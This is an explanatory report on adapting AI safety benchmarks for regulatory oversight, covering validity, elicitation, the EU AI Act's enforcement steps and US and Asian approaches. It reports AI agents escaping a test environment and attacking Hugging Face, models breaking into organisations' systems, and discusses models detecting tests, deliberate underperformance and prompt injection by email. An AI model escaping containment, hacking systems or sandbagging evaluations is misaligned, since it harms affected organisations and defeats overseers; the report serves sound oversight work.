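# How governments and national institutes can adapt AI safety benchmarks for regulatory oversight

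## What safety benchmarks are and what changes when governments rely on them

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare AI models, especially large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A safety benchmark tests for harmful behavior or capabilities. It might test whether a model gives dangerous instructions, leaks private data, repeats stereotypes or can explain how to break into a computer network.

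Most safety benchmarks began as research tools. Their makers wanted to compare models or check whether a new training method had helped, and a rough answer was often good enough. Governments now want to use the same scores to check whether companies are complying with the law, to investigate what a new model can do before its release, and sometimes to justify restricting it. How well a benchmark serves these purposes depends on how it works.

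### From a question to a score

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric (a way of scoring) that together stand in for some phenomenon. Its example is GSM8K, a well-known mathematics benchmark in which the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is "exact match", which gives credit only when the answer is identical to the one on file.

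Each problem is a test item. One might ask how many loaves a baker sells in total after selling 12 in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. Software puts the problem in a prompt (the text sent to the model), perhaps with an instruction to reply with only a number. The model writes an answer. A scorer, usually another short program, compares that answer with the stored one, 18, and records a 1 if they match or a 0 if they don't. A model that gets 870 of 1,000 such items right has an aggregate score of 87%.

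Even on an arithmetic question, a model that correctly answers "eighteen" may get a 0 if the expected answer is written as "18". Safety questions rarely have such a simple answer. When a test item asks for help tracking down an ex-partner, for example, the scorer has to decide whether a three-paragraph reply is harmful. A common solution is an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the first one's answers, often against a written marking scheme. Judges also make mistakes, so *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises checking the judge's marks against human marks on a representative sample.

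DualChem is a recent safety benchmark that Scale AI built with a US government testing centre. Its 600 questions cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale tested about 30 models on it. According to the company's own figures, reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, models generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. In most cases, the models answered questions even after recognising them as potentially dangerous. A single aggregate score would blur the difference between what a model knows and how it responds to risky questions.

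An evaluation is the whole process of testing a model for a stated purpose, from choosing the test items to writing up the result, and a benchmark is at most one part of it. Usage varies, however. The International Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation" and the larger exercise a "testing run", so readers comparing official documents need to check which meaning applies.

### What a score measures

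A construct is the ability or tendency that testers want to measure, such as skill at cyberattacks or willingness to deceive a user. Nobody can observe a construct directly, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it claims to. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its problem-setters choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers. A safety benchmark can fail in the same way. If every harmful item in a test of refusals contains the word "bomb", a model can score 100% by refusing whenever that word appears. It will then refuse a history student who asks about bombs in a war and help a bomb-maker who writes "device". Only 53.4% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark had construct validity,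 and the review singles out "harmlessness" as a concept with a contested definition.

A test can measure the right construct and still lack external validity, the degree to which its results hold in real use. For example, a model might refuse a blunt one-line request but comply after an hour of friendly conversation. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and the International Network warns that a model can detect such cues without mentioning them in its output.

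A benchmark result is reproducible if another team using the same method gets the same result within the stated uncertainty. Two agencies that run the same benchmark on the same model can get different scores, even if both do their work properly, because they rent access from different cloud companies. One company may run a compressed version of the model, or a version that can take in less text at a time. Some variation remains even when testers set the model's deliberate randomness to zero.

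Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a model shows the ability that testers are measuring. A model that fails a hard problem when it must answer at once may solve it when it can work through the steps. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the first year of AISI, the UK's national testing body, lists the methods the institute uses, including rewording prompts, extra training on similar tasks and connecting the model to software tools. The institute acknowledged that it was still far from being able to claim that it could get as much out of a model as a motivated person could. Scores also come out too high if testers tune their prompts on the same items that they later use for the final score.

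Safeguards are measures developers use to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its output. They make any low score harder to interpret. A model that gets 5% on questions about nerve agents may have very little capability in chemistry, or its safeguards may be blocking correct answers it could otherwise give. The two cases call for different responses from a government, because the second model becomes dangerous once someone gets around its safeguards.

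### Kinds of test

A capability test measures what a model can do. If the worry is that a model could help an untrained person make a poison, testers might switch off its safeguards, ask it several hundred toxicology questions and count the correct answers. A safeguard test leaves the protections on while people or programs try to break them with disguised requests or jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules). A regulator can infer little about how a model would do on one kind of test from good results on the other.

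Propensity evaluations measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, rather than whether it can. For example, testers might give a model a task that it can complete only by lying to a customer, and count how often it lies. A model's tendencies are probably more sensitive than its abilities to small changes in wording and setting.

Agent tests evaluate agents, which *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) defines as systems that can work out the steps a job requires and carry them out using tools. AISI has often used "capture the flag" exercises, in which an agent has to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of text. Scoring is simple because the agent either finds the text or doesn't. Setting up the test is harder because the result depends on both the model and the software around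 it, and better tools can turn a failure into a success.

Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people do a task. One group works with the model, another with an internet search or other existing tools, and researchers compare how well each does. These studies come closest to testing the original worry about the untrained poisoner, but they are slow and expensive, and participants must work on harmless stand-ins for the real task. Scale's research lead told FedScoop that DualChem's makers wanted to know how much uplift a novice could get from a model. Models' answers to a set of questions can hint at this, but measuring it requires human participants.

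In its first year, AISI combined these methods in tiers. It started with a few days of automated tests. A worrying result led to one or two weeks of closer manual work, and a very worrying result led to several weeks of work with outside experts and possibly an uplift study. AISI described this system as an ideal it was working towards, and it did not know how often the automated tests would miss a danger that the later tiers would have caught. It also advised against drawing strong claims from automated testing alone.

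### Public bodies and their tools

Most government bodies that test AI models are public institutes, which can investigate and advise but usually cannot give orders to developers. A regulator has legal power to demand information, restrict a product or impose a penalty.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has an advisory role. Marta Granados Hernández writes in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA that it has evaluated more than 30 advanced models but cannot impose decisions on companies or governments. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, from late 2026, the Prime Minister asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's expertise, treating their cooperation as voluntary.

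Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and also works by consent. In early 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* put out for comment CAISI's draft testing guide, which is meant for voluntary adoption. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models that August, but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Later in 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most of its testing guidance carries the older name. Its independence is in some doubt because two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press, in a story América TeVé ran as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a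 la Casa Blanca*, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The EU AI Office is the exception because it is part of the European Commission, which enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models and can fine the models' providers. Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Canada and France have institutes closer to the British type (France's is called INESIA), and other authorities enforce whatever AI laws those countries have.

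All of these bodies belong to the International Network, which dates from November 2024 and also includes Australia and Kenya. It was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025, when its members met in San Diego and adopted the present, longer name, which omits the word "safety". The members now concentrate on how to measure well, through shared guidance and joint tests. According to the British government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, this new focus reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and the UK became coordinator. Members also pursue national aims through the Network. NIST (2026), for example, stated that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to advocate for US interests and rigorous measurement.

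UK AISI created Inspect, and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation hosts Moonshot. Both are free software for running tests and come with many public benchmarks installed. They send the prompts, handle errors and log every exchange, so a second agency can repeat a run without writing its own code. The regulator still has to decide whether an installed benchmark suits its question.

### When a score supports a legal decision

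Lawmakers have mostly left the choice of benchmark open. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and China's interim rules on generative AI all increase the demand for evidence of safety, but none prescribes a particular benchmark. An authority that relies on a score has therefore chosen the test itself and is accountable for that choice.

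Errors that researchers can tolerate become serious when a regulator relies on a benchmark. Suppose a hypothetical test of dangerous knowledge has 200 items, ten of which have the wrong answer on file. This hardly affects a comparison of strong models, because each of them loses roughly the same ten items and the ranking stays the same. But suppose a regulator restricts every model that scores 80% or more. A model that answers 165 items correctly, including those ten, should score 82.5%. With the faulty answer key it scores 155, or 77.5%, and is sold without restriction. A different fault could push a harmless model over the threshold, and its developer could lose a product. Both mistakes harm people outside the laboratory. Research practice is poor preparation for this use, since only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests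 to compare results.

The tested company also has more reason to care about the score. Developers have long wanted high scores for marketing, but a legal threshold can give them a reason to want low scores on tests of dangerous abilities. A clumsy prompt or a model that refuses to answer is enough to produce a low score. AISI reported concern that AI systems might in future be manipulated to fail specific tests. On tests where developers want high scores, such as tests of safeguards, the danger is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test items or close copies of them during training. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how a system could win regulatory approval on a worn-out or strategically designed test and still carry quite different risks from those its score implies. The obvious defence is to keep the test items secret. Scale recommends this and has a commercial interest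 because it sells tests, but NIST has also moved in this direction with a programme that evaluates models on data they have not seen, described in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

Keeping a benchmark secret conflicts with the developer's right to object. A company can complain publicly about its place in a research ranking, but if a result leads to a restriction, the company can challenge the finding and will want to see the test items, the prompts and the judge's scores. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), treats good reporting as a precondition of meaningful oversight. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Canadian institute would still withhold dangerous material and details that could compromise a test.

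Finally, the score has to relate to a category in the law, and many don't. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the risks covered by the EU's rules for the most capable models. None of the questions addressed evasion of human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or the ability to do AI research. A company could therefore have submitted extensive results on bias and factual errors without addressing those three categories of risk. Newer benchmarks may have narrowed the gap. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) also observes that most evaluation research concerns models, whereas people use applications built on top of them. A test of one component may not satisfy a rule about the whole product.

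Official guidance does not yet close this gap. The International Network expressly leaves the interpretation of results out of its guide. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still lists as an open question whether testers should work from a risk model, a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real harm. The members do agree that testers must state what they are evaluating for before they begin. INESIA's advice, as AISI summarises it, is more useful to a regulator because testers start by settling which decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step.

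## Turning a legal duty into a question that a test can answer

Companies that offer the most advanced AI models in the EU have a legal duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. A test can't measure that duty directly, so someone first has to decide which fact about the model or the company's conduct would settle the legal point, and then find a task that reveals it. INESIA advises starting with the decision that a result could change. A regulator can apply this advice by writing down, before testing, what it will do if the score is high, low or unclear. If it would do the same thing in all three cases, the test is not worth running.

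### Decisions and the evidence they need

Test results can inform at least five kinds of official decision, and some of these decisions may require much stronger evidence than others.

| Decision | What the authority has to establish | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying a model, so that stricter rules apply | The model belongs to a category that the law defines | Scores on several benchmarks, set beside those of models already in the category; facts such as the computing power behind the model |
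| Checking a developer's own tests | The developer chose suitable tests, ran them competently and reported them honestly | Prompts, settings and logs; a rerun of some of the tests by someone else |
| Opening an investigation | There is reason to suspect a breach or a serious risk | One credible sign of trouble, such as an incident report, a complaint or a surprising score |
| Restricting a model | The model poses a risk grave enough to justify the measure, and a milder measure would not do | Repeated tests with strong elicitation, with safeguards on and off; a stated uncertainty; reasons to think that the tasks resemble real harm |
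| Buying a model | The product does the buyer's job safely in the buyer's setting | Tests of the complete product with the buyer's own tasks, languages and staff |

The evidence has to be stronger where a mistake would do more harm. A rough benchmark score from a public institute can be enough to start an investigation, because one that finds nothing takes only some staff time and a few letters. The same score would be a poor reason to take a product away from its users.

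A regulator that checks a developer's tests is judging the developer's work more than the model, and it may find the tests careless even if the model turns out to be harmless. Buyers care more about the finished product. A city that wants a chatbot for its housing office cares little how the developer tested the underlying model if the chatbot gives tenants wrong advice.

### The EU's route from duty to fine

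The EU AI Act covers most of these decisions in a series of articles that runs from classification to fines. Article 51 sets out which general-purpose models are classified as having "systemic risk". General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their products. Under the definition attached to the Act's *Article 92*, a systemic risk is specific to models with high-impact capabilities. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society, and it must be able to spread widely.

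High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, and Article 51 lists benchmarks among the tools for judging them. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). Benchmarks therefore matter mostly when a provider (the company that puts the model on the market) argues that its model is an exception, or when the Commission wants to classify a model that used less computing power. Because the definition is relative, a benchmark that only ranks models can help even if nobody knows what a score of 70% means for public safety. But it can't rank the top models if it is saturated, meaning that they all score near the maximum.

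Article 55 requires providers of models in this class to evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. A company can break these rules without having built a dangerous model. If it never tested whether its model helps with cyberattacks, a reassuring result from the regulator's own test doesn't make up for the omission.

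Much of the evidence on these duties comes from the companies themselves. The European Commission has them submit incident reports, along with a safety framework and a report on each model. The framework and model reports come from the Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify such claims, including evaluation results.

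The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred first step when the AI Office has doubts, with formal powers kept for cases where dialogue falls short. The mildest formal power is a request for information under Article 91. According to a law firm's article on Mondaq, the request must state its legal basis and purpose, list the information the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer.

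Under Article 92, the AI Office may itself evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, a committee of the member states. It may do so to check whether a provider has complied, if the answers under Article 91 were insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

The legal ground for a test affects how the tester should run it. Suppose a provider reports that its model solved few hacking tasks. To check compliance, the AI Office might rerun those tasks with the provider's prompts and settings to see whether it gets the same score. To investigate the risk, it should drop the provider's settings and try as hard as a capable attacker would to get the model to succeed. The provider might pass the check on its reporting even if the investigation finds a serious danger that the provider's tests missed.

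When the AI Office requests access to a model, it must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for the request, so it has to know what it wants to find out before it gets the model. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about internal testing and safeguards. This could avoid an unnecessary evaluation, for example if the provider has already run the same tests and will hand over the logs. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to do the testing on its behalf.

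Under Article 93, the Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk and, as a last resort, can have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. A demand to reduce a risk has to follow an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. For testers, this may be the most important wording in the series, because it sets, if only vaguely, the standard their evidence has to meet. One automated benchmark run might raise a serious concern, but substantiating it would presumably take repeated runs, a check of the scoring and some reason to believe that a model that succeeds on the tasks would be dangerous outside the laboratory.

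Article 101 caps fines at €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million, and one with €100 million could owe up to €15 million, since 3% of its turnover is only €3 million. The Commission has to establish that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and the provider has a right to be heard before it is fined. A provider can also be fined for ignoring an information request or obstructing an evaluation, regardless of what its model can do.

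The steps don't have to follow a strict order. For example, the AI Office can investigate systemic risk under Article 92 without first requesting information. According to a commentary summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, the AI Office's early choices about sequence, and how it treats companies that signed the Code of Practice, will affect how seriously providers take the EU's approach.

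### The first information requests

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first requests for information later that month, probably on 24 August. Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The article on Mondaq gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) and Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post about enforcing the Act that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, published on the weekend of 29 August. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026),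 which mentions the post, reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, but gives no sending date.

Some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions about protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, the company's response to outside safety recommendations, and monitoring after release. Other questions concerned copyright. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. It is a little unclear how soon a company can be penalized for not answering. The Mondaq article describes such requests as binding, while Euractiv describes a second request as the next step, with a fine only if the company ignores that too.

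A company can answer all of these questions with documents, and a benchmark would add little. The events that prompted the questions were harder to deal with. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models left the closed environment in which the company was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Virkkunen told the German news agency dpa that the companies the Commission had questioned included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic*, 9 October 2026).

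The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions on Friday 6 November. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, as they must, but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

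Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources for its report that the next step would be formal proceedings against both companies, in December 2026 or possibly January. The Commission's spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. By that account, the Commission had not yet used its power to evaluate a model in either case.

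Before it does, it will have to settle whether the Act covers these events at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this doubt in October. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. If the agents ran on such a model, even a flawless test would measure something the Act doesn't cover. Bloomberg's sources suggest avoiding this problem by treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then mainly need evidence of what the company knew and what precautions it took. Tests could help show whether the company should have foreseen the danger.

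### The United States, South Korea and the UK

The EU makes the duties public but leaves the choice of test mostly open. The US government has specified a test more firmly but keeps it secret, and what follows from the result is voluntary. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

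The benchmark thus classifies models, and the label has a fairly mild consequence. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they release it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

On 3 August the White House said the voluntary framework for this testing was final. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, noted that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or a starting date. No report of the document's release seems to have appeared by mid-October.

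There is a good case for keeping attack tasks secret, but a weaker one for secrecy about who checks the result. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from the developers concerned. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the federation accepts that its proposal would add time and cost.

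The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, is a single page of voluntary promises, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models for dangers such as unintended hacking, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports doubts about how strict and clear the controls are.

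The accord now has target dates. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees will aim to meet by the same day. An auditor under the accord has to find out whether a company's controls work, which requires testing safeguards and inspecting logs. A classified score for hacking ability would help only indirectly.

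The US Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. If a company advertised that its chatbot refuses requests for malware, a tester could send the chatbot such requests and check whether it refuses. The test would not require a limit on dangerous capabilities, because the company's claim would be the standard.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. It requires developers of systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and to report on this work to the science ministry. The UK has no comparable statute for general-purpose models. UK AISI tests them by agreement with their developers, and a British regulator that wants to act on a result must base its legal question on existing law, such as data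 protection or product safety.

### From a legal term to a test item

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) names "cyber offence" as one of the systemic risks. To test for it, a regulator has to turn the legal term into a threat scenario, the scenario into a measurable ability, and the ability into a set of tasks. A developer could dispute the inference behind each step.

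The regulator begins with a scenario in which a small criminal group with little technical skill uses a model to break into hospital networks and demand ransoms. This appears to be the sort of event the law was meant to cover, and the regulator can check that against the definition of systemic risk. Harm to public health is easy to foresee if hospitals lose their records, and it can spread widely if the same method works on hundreds of hospitals. Testing the model cannot establish some parts of the definition, such as how many people use it, which the regulator would have to learn from sales figures.

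The regulator next chooses which ability to test for. The group might lack several things, including a way to collect the ransom, but suppose its main difficulty is moving from one infected office computer to the machines that hold patient records. The regulator infers that a model that can do this would make the attack much more likely. This is a claim about criminals, so the evidence for it has to come from police files, security firms or human uplift studies. If free software already does the job well, the model adds little and the regulator has picked the wrong ability.

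The regulator then needs tasks, so it might build imitation hospital networks, hide a piece of text on the records server and see whether an agent can retrieve it. It infers that success on these networks reflects the general ability, and whether that inference holds is a question of construct validity. An imitation network may be too easy because nobody is defending it, or so unusual that a model that would do well in a real hospital gets stuck.

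After the test, the regulator has to reason back along the same path, from the score to the ability, from the ability to the attack, and from the attack to the words of the law. If any step is wrong, the finding is unsound. A high score is fairly good evidence that the model has the ability, provided the tasks weren't in its training data, so the weak point is more likely to be the claim about criminals. When the score is low, the main doubt is about the testing, especially the elicitation. The members of the International Network have left open whether testers should always work from such a risk model, but a regulator that means to restrict a product has less choice, because it must prove the link to harm.

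"Loss of control", another of the Commission's categories, is harder to test for. The Hugging Face attack suggests a scenario in which agents leave a closed environment because doing so helps them with their task. Testers would then need to measure an agent's propensity to leave. They could give it a very difficult assignment in a network that is sealed except for one forbidden exit, and count how often it uses that exit. The result would apply outside the laboratory only if the agent behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. The regulator can't take that for granted, so a low count would be weak evidence that the agent would stay contained in real use.

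### Testing a model or testing a product

Testers also have to run the tasks on the right object, whether that is a model or a deployed system. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's 2026 paper is about the difference between testing the two. A model takes in text, and sometimes images or sound, and produces output. A deployed system adds instructions hidden from the user, input and output filters, documents it can search, software it can operate and rules about who may log in.

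These additions can make a system safer or more dangerous than the model alone. A model that gives dangerous chemistry advice in direct testing may be harmless inside a banking app that rejects every question unrelated to accounts. A model with a good safety record may do damage once an employer connects it to the company's email, because a stranger can then email it hidden instructions. The fault may also lie entirely outside the model. A hospital chatbot that searches an outdated list of medicines will recommend wrong doses even if its model scored well on a medical benchmark.

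Whether to test the model or the system built on it depends on who has the legal duty. The EU's rules on systemic risk bind the model's provider, so a test under Article 92 starts with the model. Its safeguards matter too, because the provider must mitigate the risk. For the banking app or the hospital chatbot, a different company may be responsible, and a national authority is often in charge. According to the article on Mondaq, the AI Office supervises a system only if the same provider or group also made the underlying model, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine.

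A test result for a model can still help the authority that supervises the product. It can show which dangers to look for, and if the model can't do something even with good tools and prompts, a product with similar tools probably can't either. If the model does badly, the authority has to test the product to find out whether its filters catch the problem. Test results for products also go out of date quickly, because a company can change the hidden instructions or switch to another model overnight. The authority should therefore record the exact version it tested and say which changes would require a new test.

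### An invented case: a limit on cyber capability

In a hypothetical country, the AI law lets the regulator restrict any model that "can carry out serious cyberattacks without expert help". The government has defined this as succeeding more than 50% of the time on an official set of cyber tasks. A developer is about to release a new model. The country's public institute will run the tests, and the regulator will decide whether the model exceeds that threshold.

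In each task, an agent built on the model must retrieve a piece of text hidden on a protected machine in a simulated company network, within a fixed time and budget. Before the institute can start, it needs to know what "50% success" means. It could be the share of all attempts that succeed, or the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in, say, ten tries. The second figure can be much higher, and it would suit a threat in which criminals can keep trying without penalty. If a failed attempt sets off an alarm and locks the attacker out, the success rate of single attempts better reflects the danger. The regulator expects well-defended targets, so it chooses the single-attempt rate, with every task counting equally.

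The wording of the law helps with the other choices. "Without expert help" means that no human may give the agent hints during a task, although the institute's own experts may prepare its tools and prompts beforehand, because a criminal could copy such a setup from the internet. "Can carry out" refers to what the model is able to do, so the institute tests the model with its safeguards off. It then repeats the tests on the product as the public would get it. The second result does not affect whether the model is over the limit, but it helps the regulator decide what to do next, since strong safeguards might make a ban unnecessary.

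The regulator follows the French advice and writes down the consequences of each result before testing begins. If the model is over the limit, the regulator will propose a restriction and hear from the developer. If it is not, the release can go ahead. If the result is too close to call, the institute will run more tests while the release waits.

The developer could still object to the number itself. Nothing in the law explains why a model that succeeds 55% of the time is a serious danger and one at 45% is not, so the government would need evidence that attackers gain something important near the limit. In this example, we assume that it has this evidence and that the limit is valid.

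## Choosing, checking and updating existing benchmarks

In the invented case, the law sets a limit of 50% and the regulator has decided how to count successes, but the institute still has no tasks. Writing all of them itself would be slow. Scale and its government partner announced their collaboration in February 2025, and its first benchmark, the DualChem set that FedScoop describes, appeared more than a year later. Most institutes will therefore look first at benchmarks that researchers and companies have already built.

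Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI's draft guide, like INESIA's advice, starts from the purpose of the test. The draft recommends automated benchmarks for tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time. It warns that they work less well where grading is subjective or where people take part in the test. From there, the work could go in this order:

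1. Survey the benchmarks that might bear on the legal question.
2. Record what each one claims to measure, how it scores answers and which risks it leaves out.
3. Map its items to the risk categories in the law.
4. Read a sample of items by hand and check the stored answers.
5. Run a weak, a middling and a strong model to see whether the difficulty is right.
6. Look for contamination.
7. List whatever no benchmark covers, and build tests for it.

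The first three steps require little more than reading, so an institute can discard many unsuitable benchmarks before it pays for experts and computing power.

### Surveying the candidates

Governments and national institutes have many existing benchmarks to choose from. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations on subjects from social bias to power-seeking. Many safety benchmarks cover one narrow topic, and many contain items written by language models, which can be unreliable. There are also broader collections, such as AILuminate from the industry group MLCommons, which covers 12 kinds of hazard and mixes public and private prompts to make the test harder for developers to game.

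Recording what a benchmark claims to measure is harder than it should be because few benchmark makers write down the limits of their work. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 72 (34%) clearly stated what they leave out. They also found that 170 tested for risks that researchers already understood well, mostly with prompts fixed in advance, and only two could reveal unforeseen dangers. A good result on a typical safety benchmark is therefore some evidence about a few familiar risks but very weak evidence about any others.

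The way these benchmarks count failures may be a bigger problem for a regulator. According to the review by Yu and colleagues, 166 of them rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, so a rude joke and a workable recipe for a nerve agent could each count as one failure. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those base the levels on earlier research, an industry standard or a similarly firm source. If the law refers to "serious" harm, the institute will probably have to grade the items itself. Yu and colleagues also recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how often real users make the requests in question. By their calculation, this can show a tenfold difference in the risk posed in use by systems with similar benchmark scores.

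### Mapping items to the law

*Bench-2-CoP* is a useful example of the third step because its researchers did the mapping on a very large scale and described how. They started from the technical reports of five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google) and listed the benchmarks that appeared there. They dropped tests of pure coding or mathematics and kept five that might have some bearing on safety:

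- MMLU, a huge collection of exam questions in 57 subjects
- BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks
- CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning
- BBQ, which tests for social stereotypes
- TruthfulQA, which tries to draw out common falsehoods

The study also included Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, to see whether it would fit the law better. Of the 194,955 questions, 115,700 came from MMLU and 58,492 from BBQ.

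The categories came from the EU's Code of Practice, which lists 13 capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and nine propensities, such as discriminatory bias. One question could belong to several categories. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, and three language models then labelled the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, scoring 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then used it to label the whole collection.

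On average across the six benchmarks, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination (stating false things as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. Each benchmark counts equally in these averages, so TruthfulQA's 790 questions have the same total weight as MMLU's 115,700. The two percentages can't be added together because one question can carry both labels.

The researchers then grouped the labels under the four systemic risks that the Code treats as most important. They counted labels, so a question with two labels counts twice.

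| Systemic risk | Labels as a share of all questions | What the questions test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | Almost entirely hallucination and bias; 642 questions on persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 1.7% | Mostly a tendency towards harmful or unlawful behaviour; 17 questions on the weapons |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | Mostly unlawful behaviour; 31 questions on cyberattacks |
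| Loss of control | 0.4% | 813 of 844 labels concern misalignment, mostly exam questions about ethical theories |

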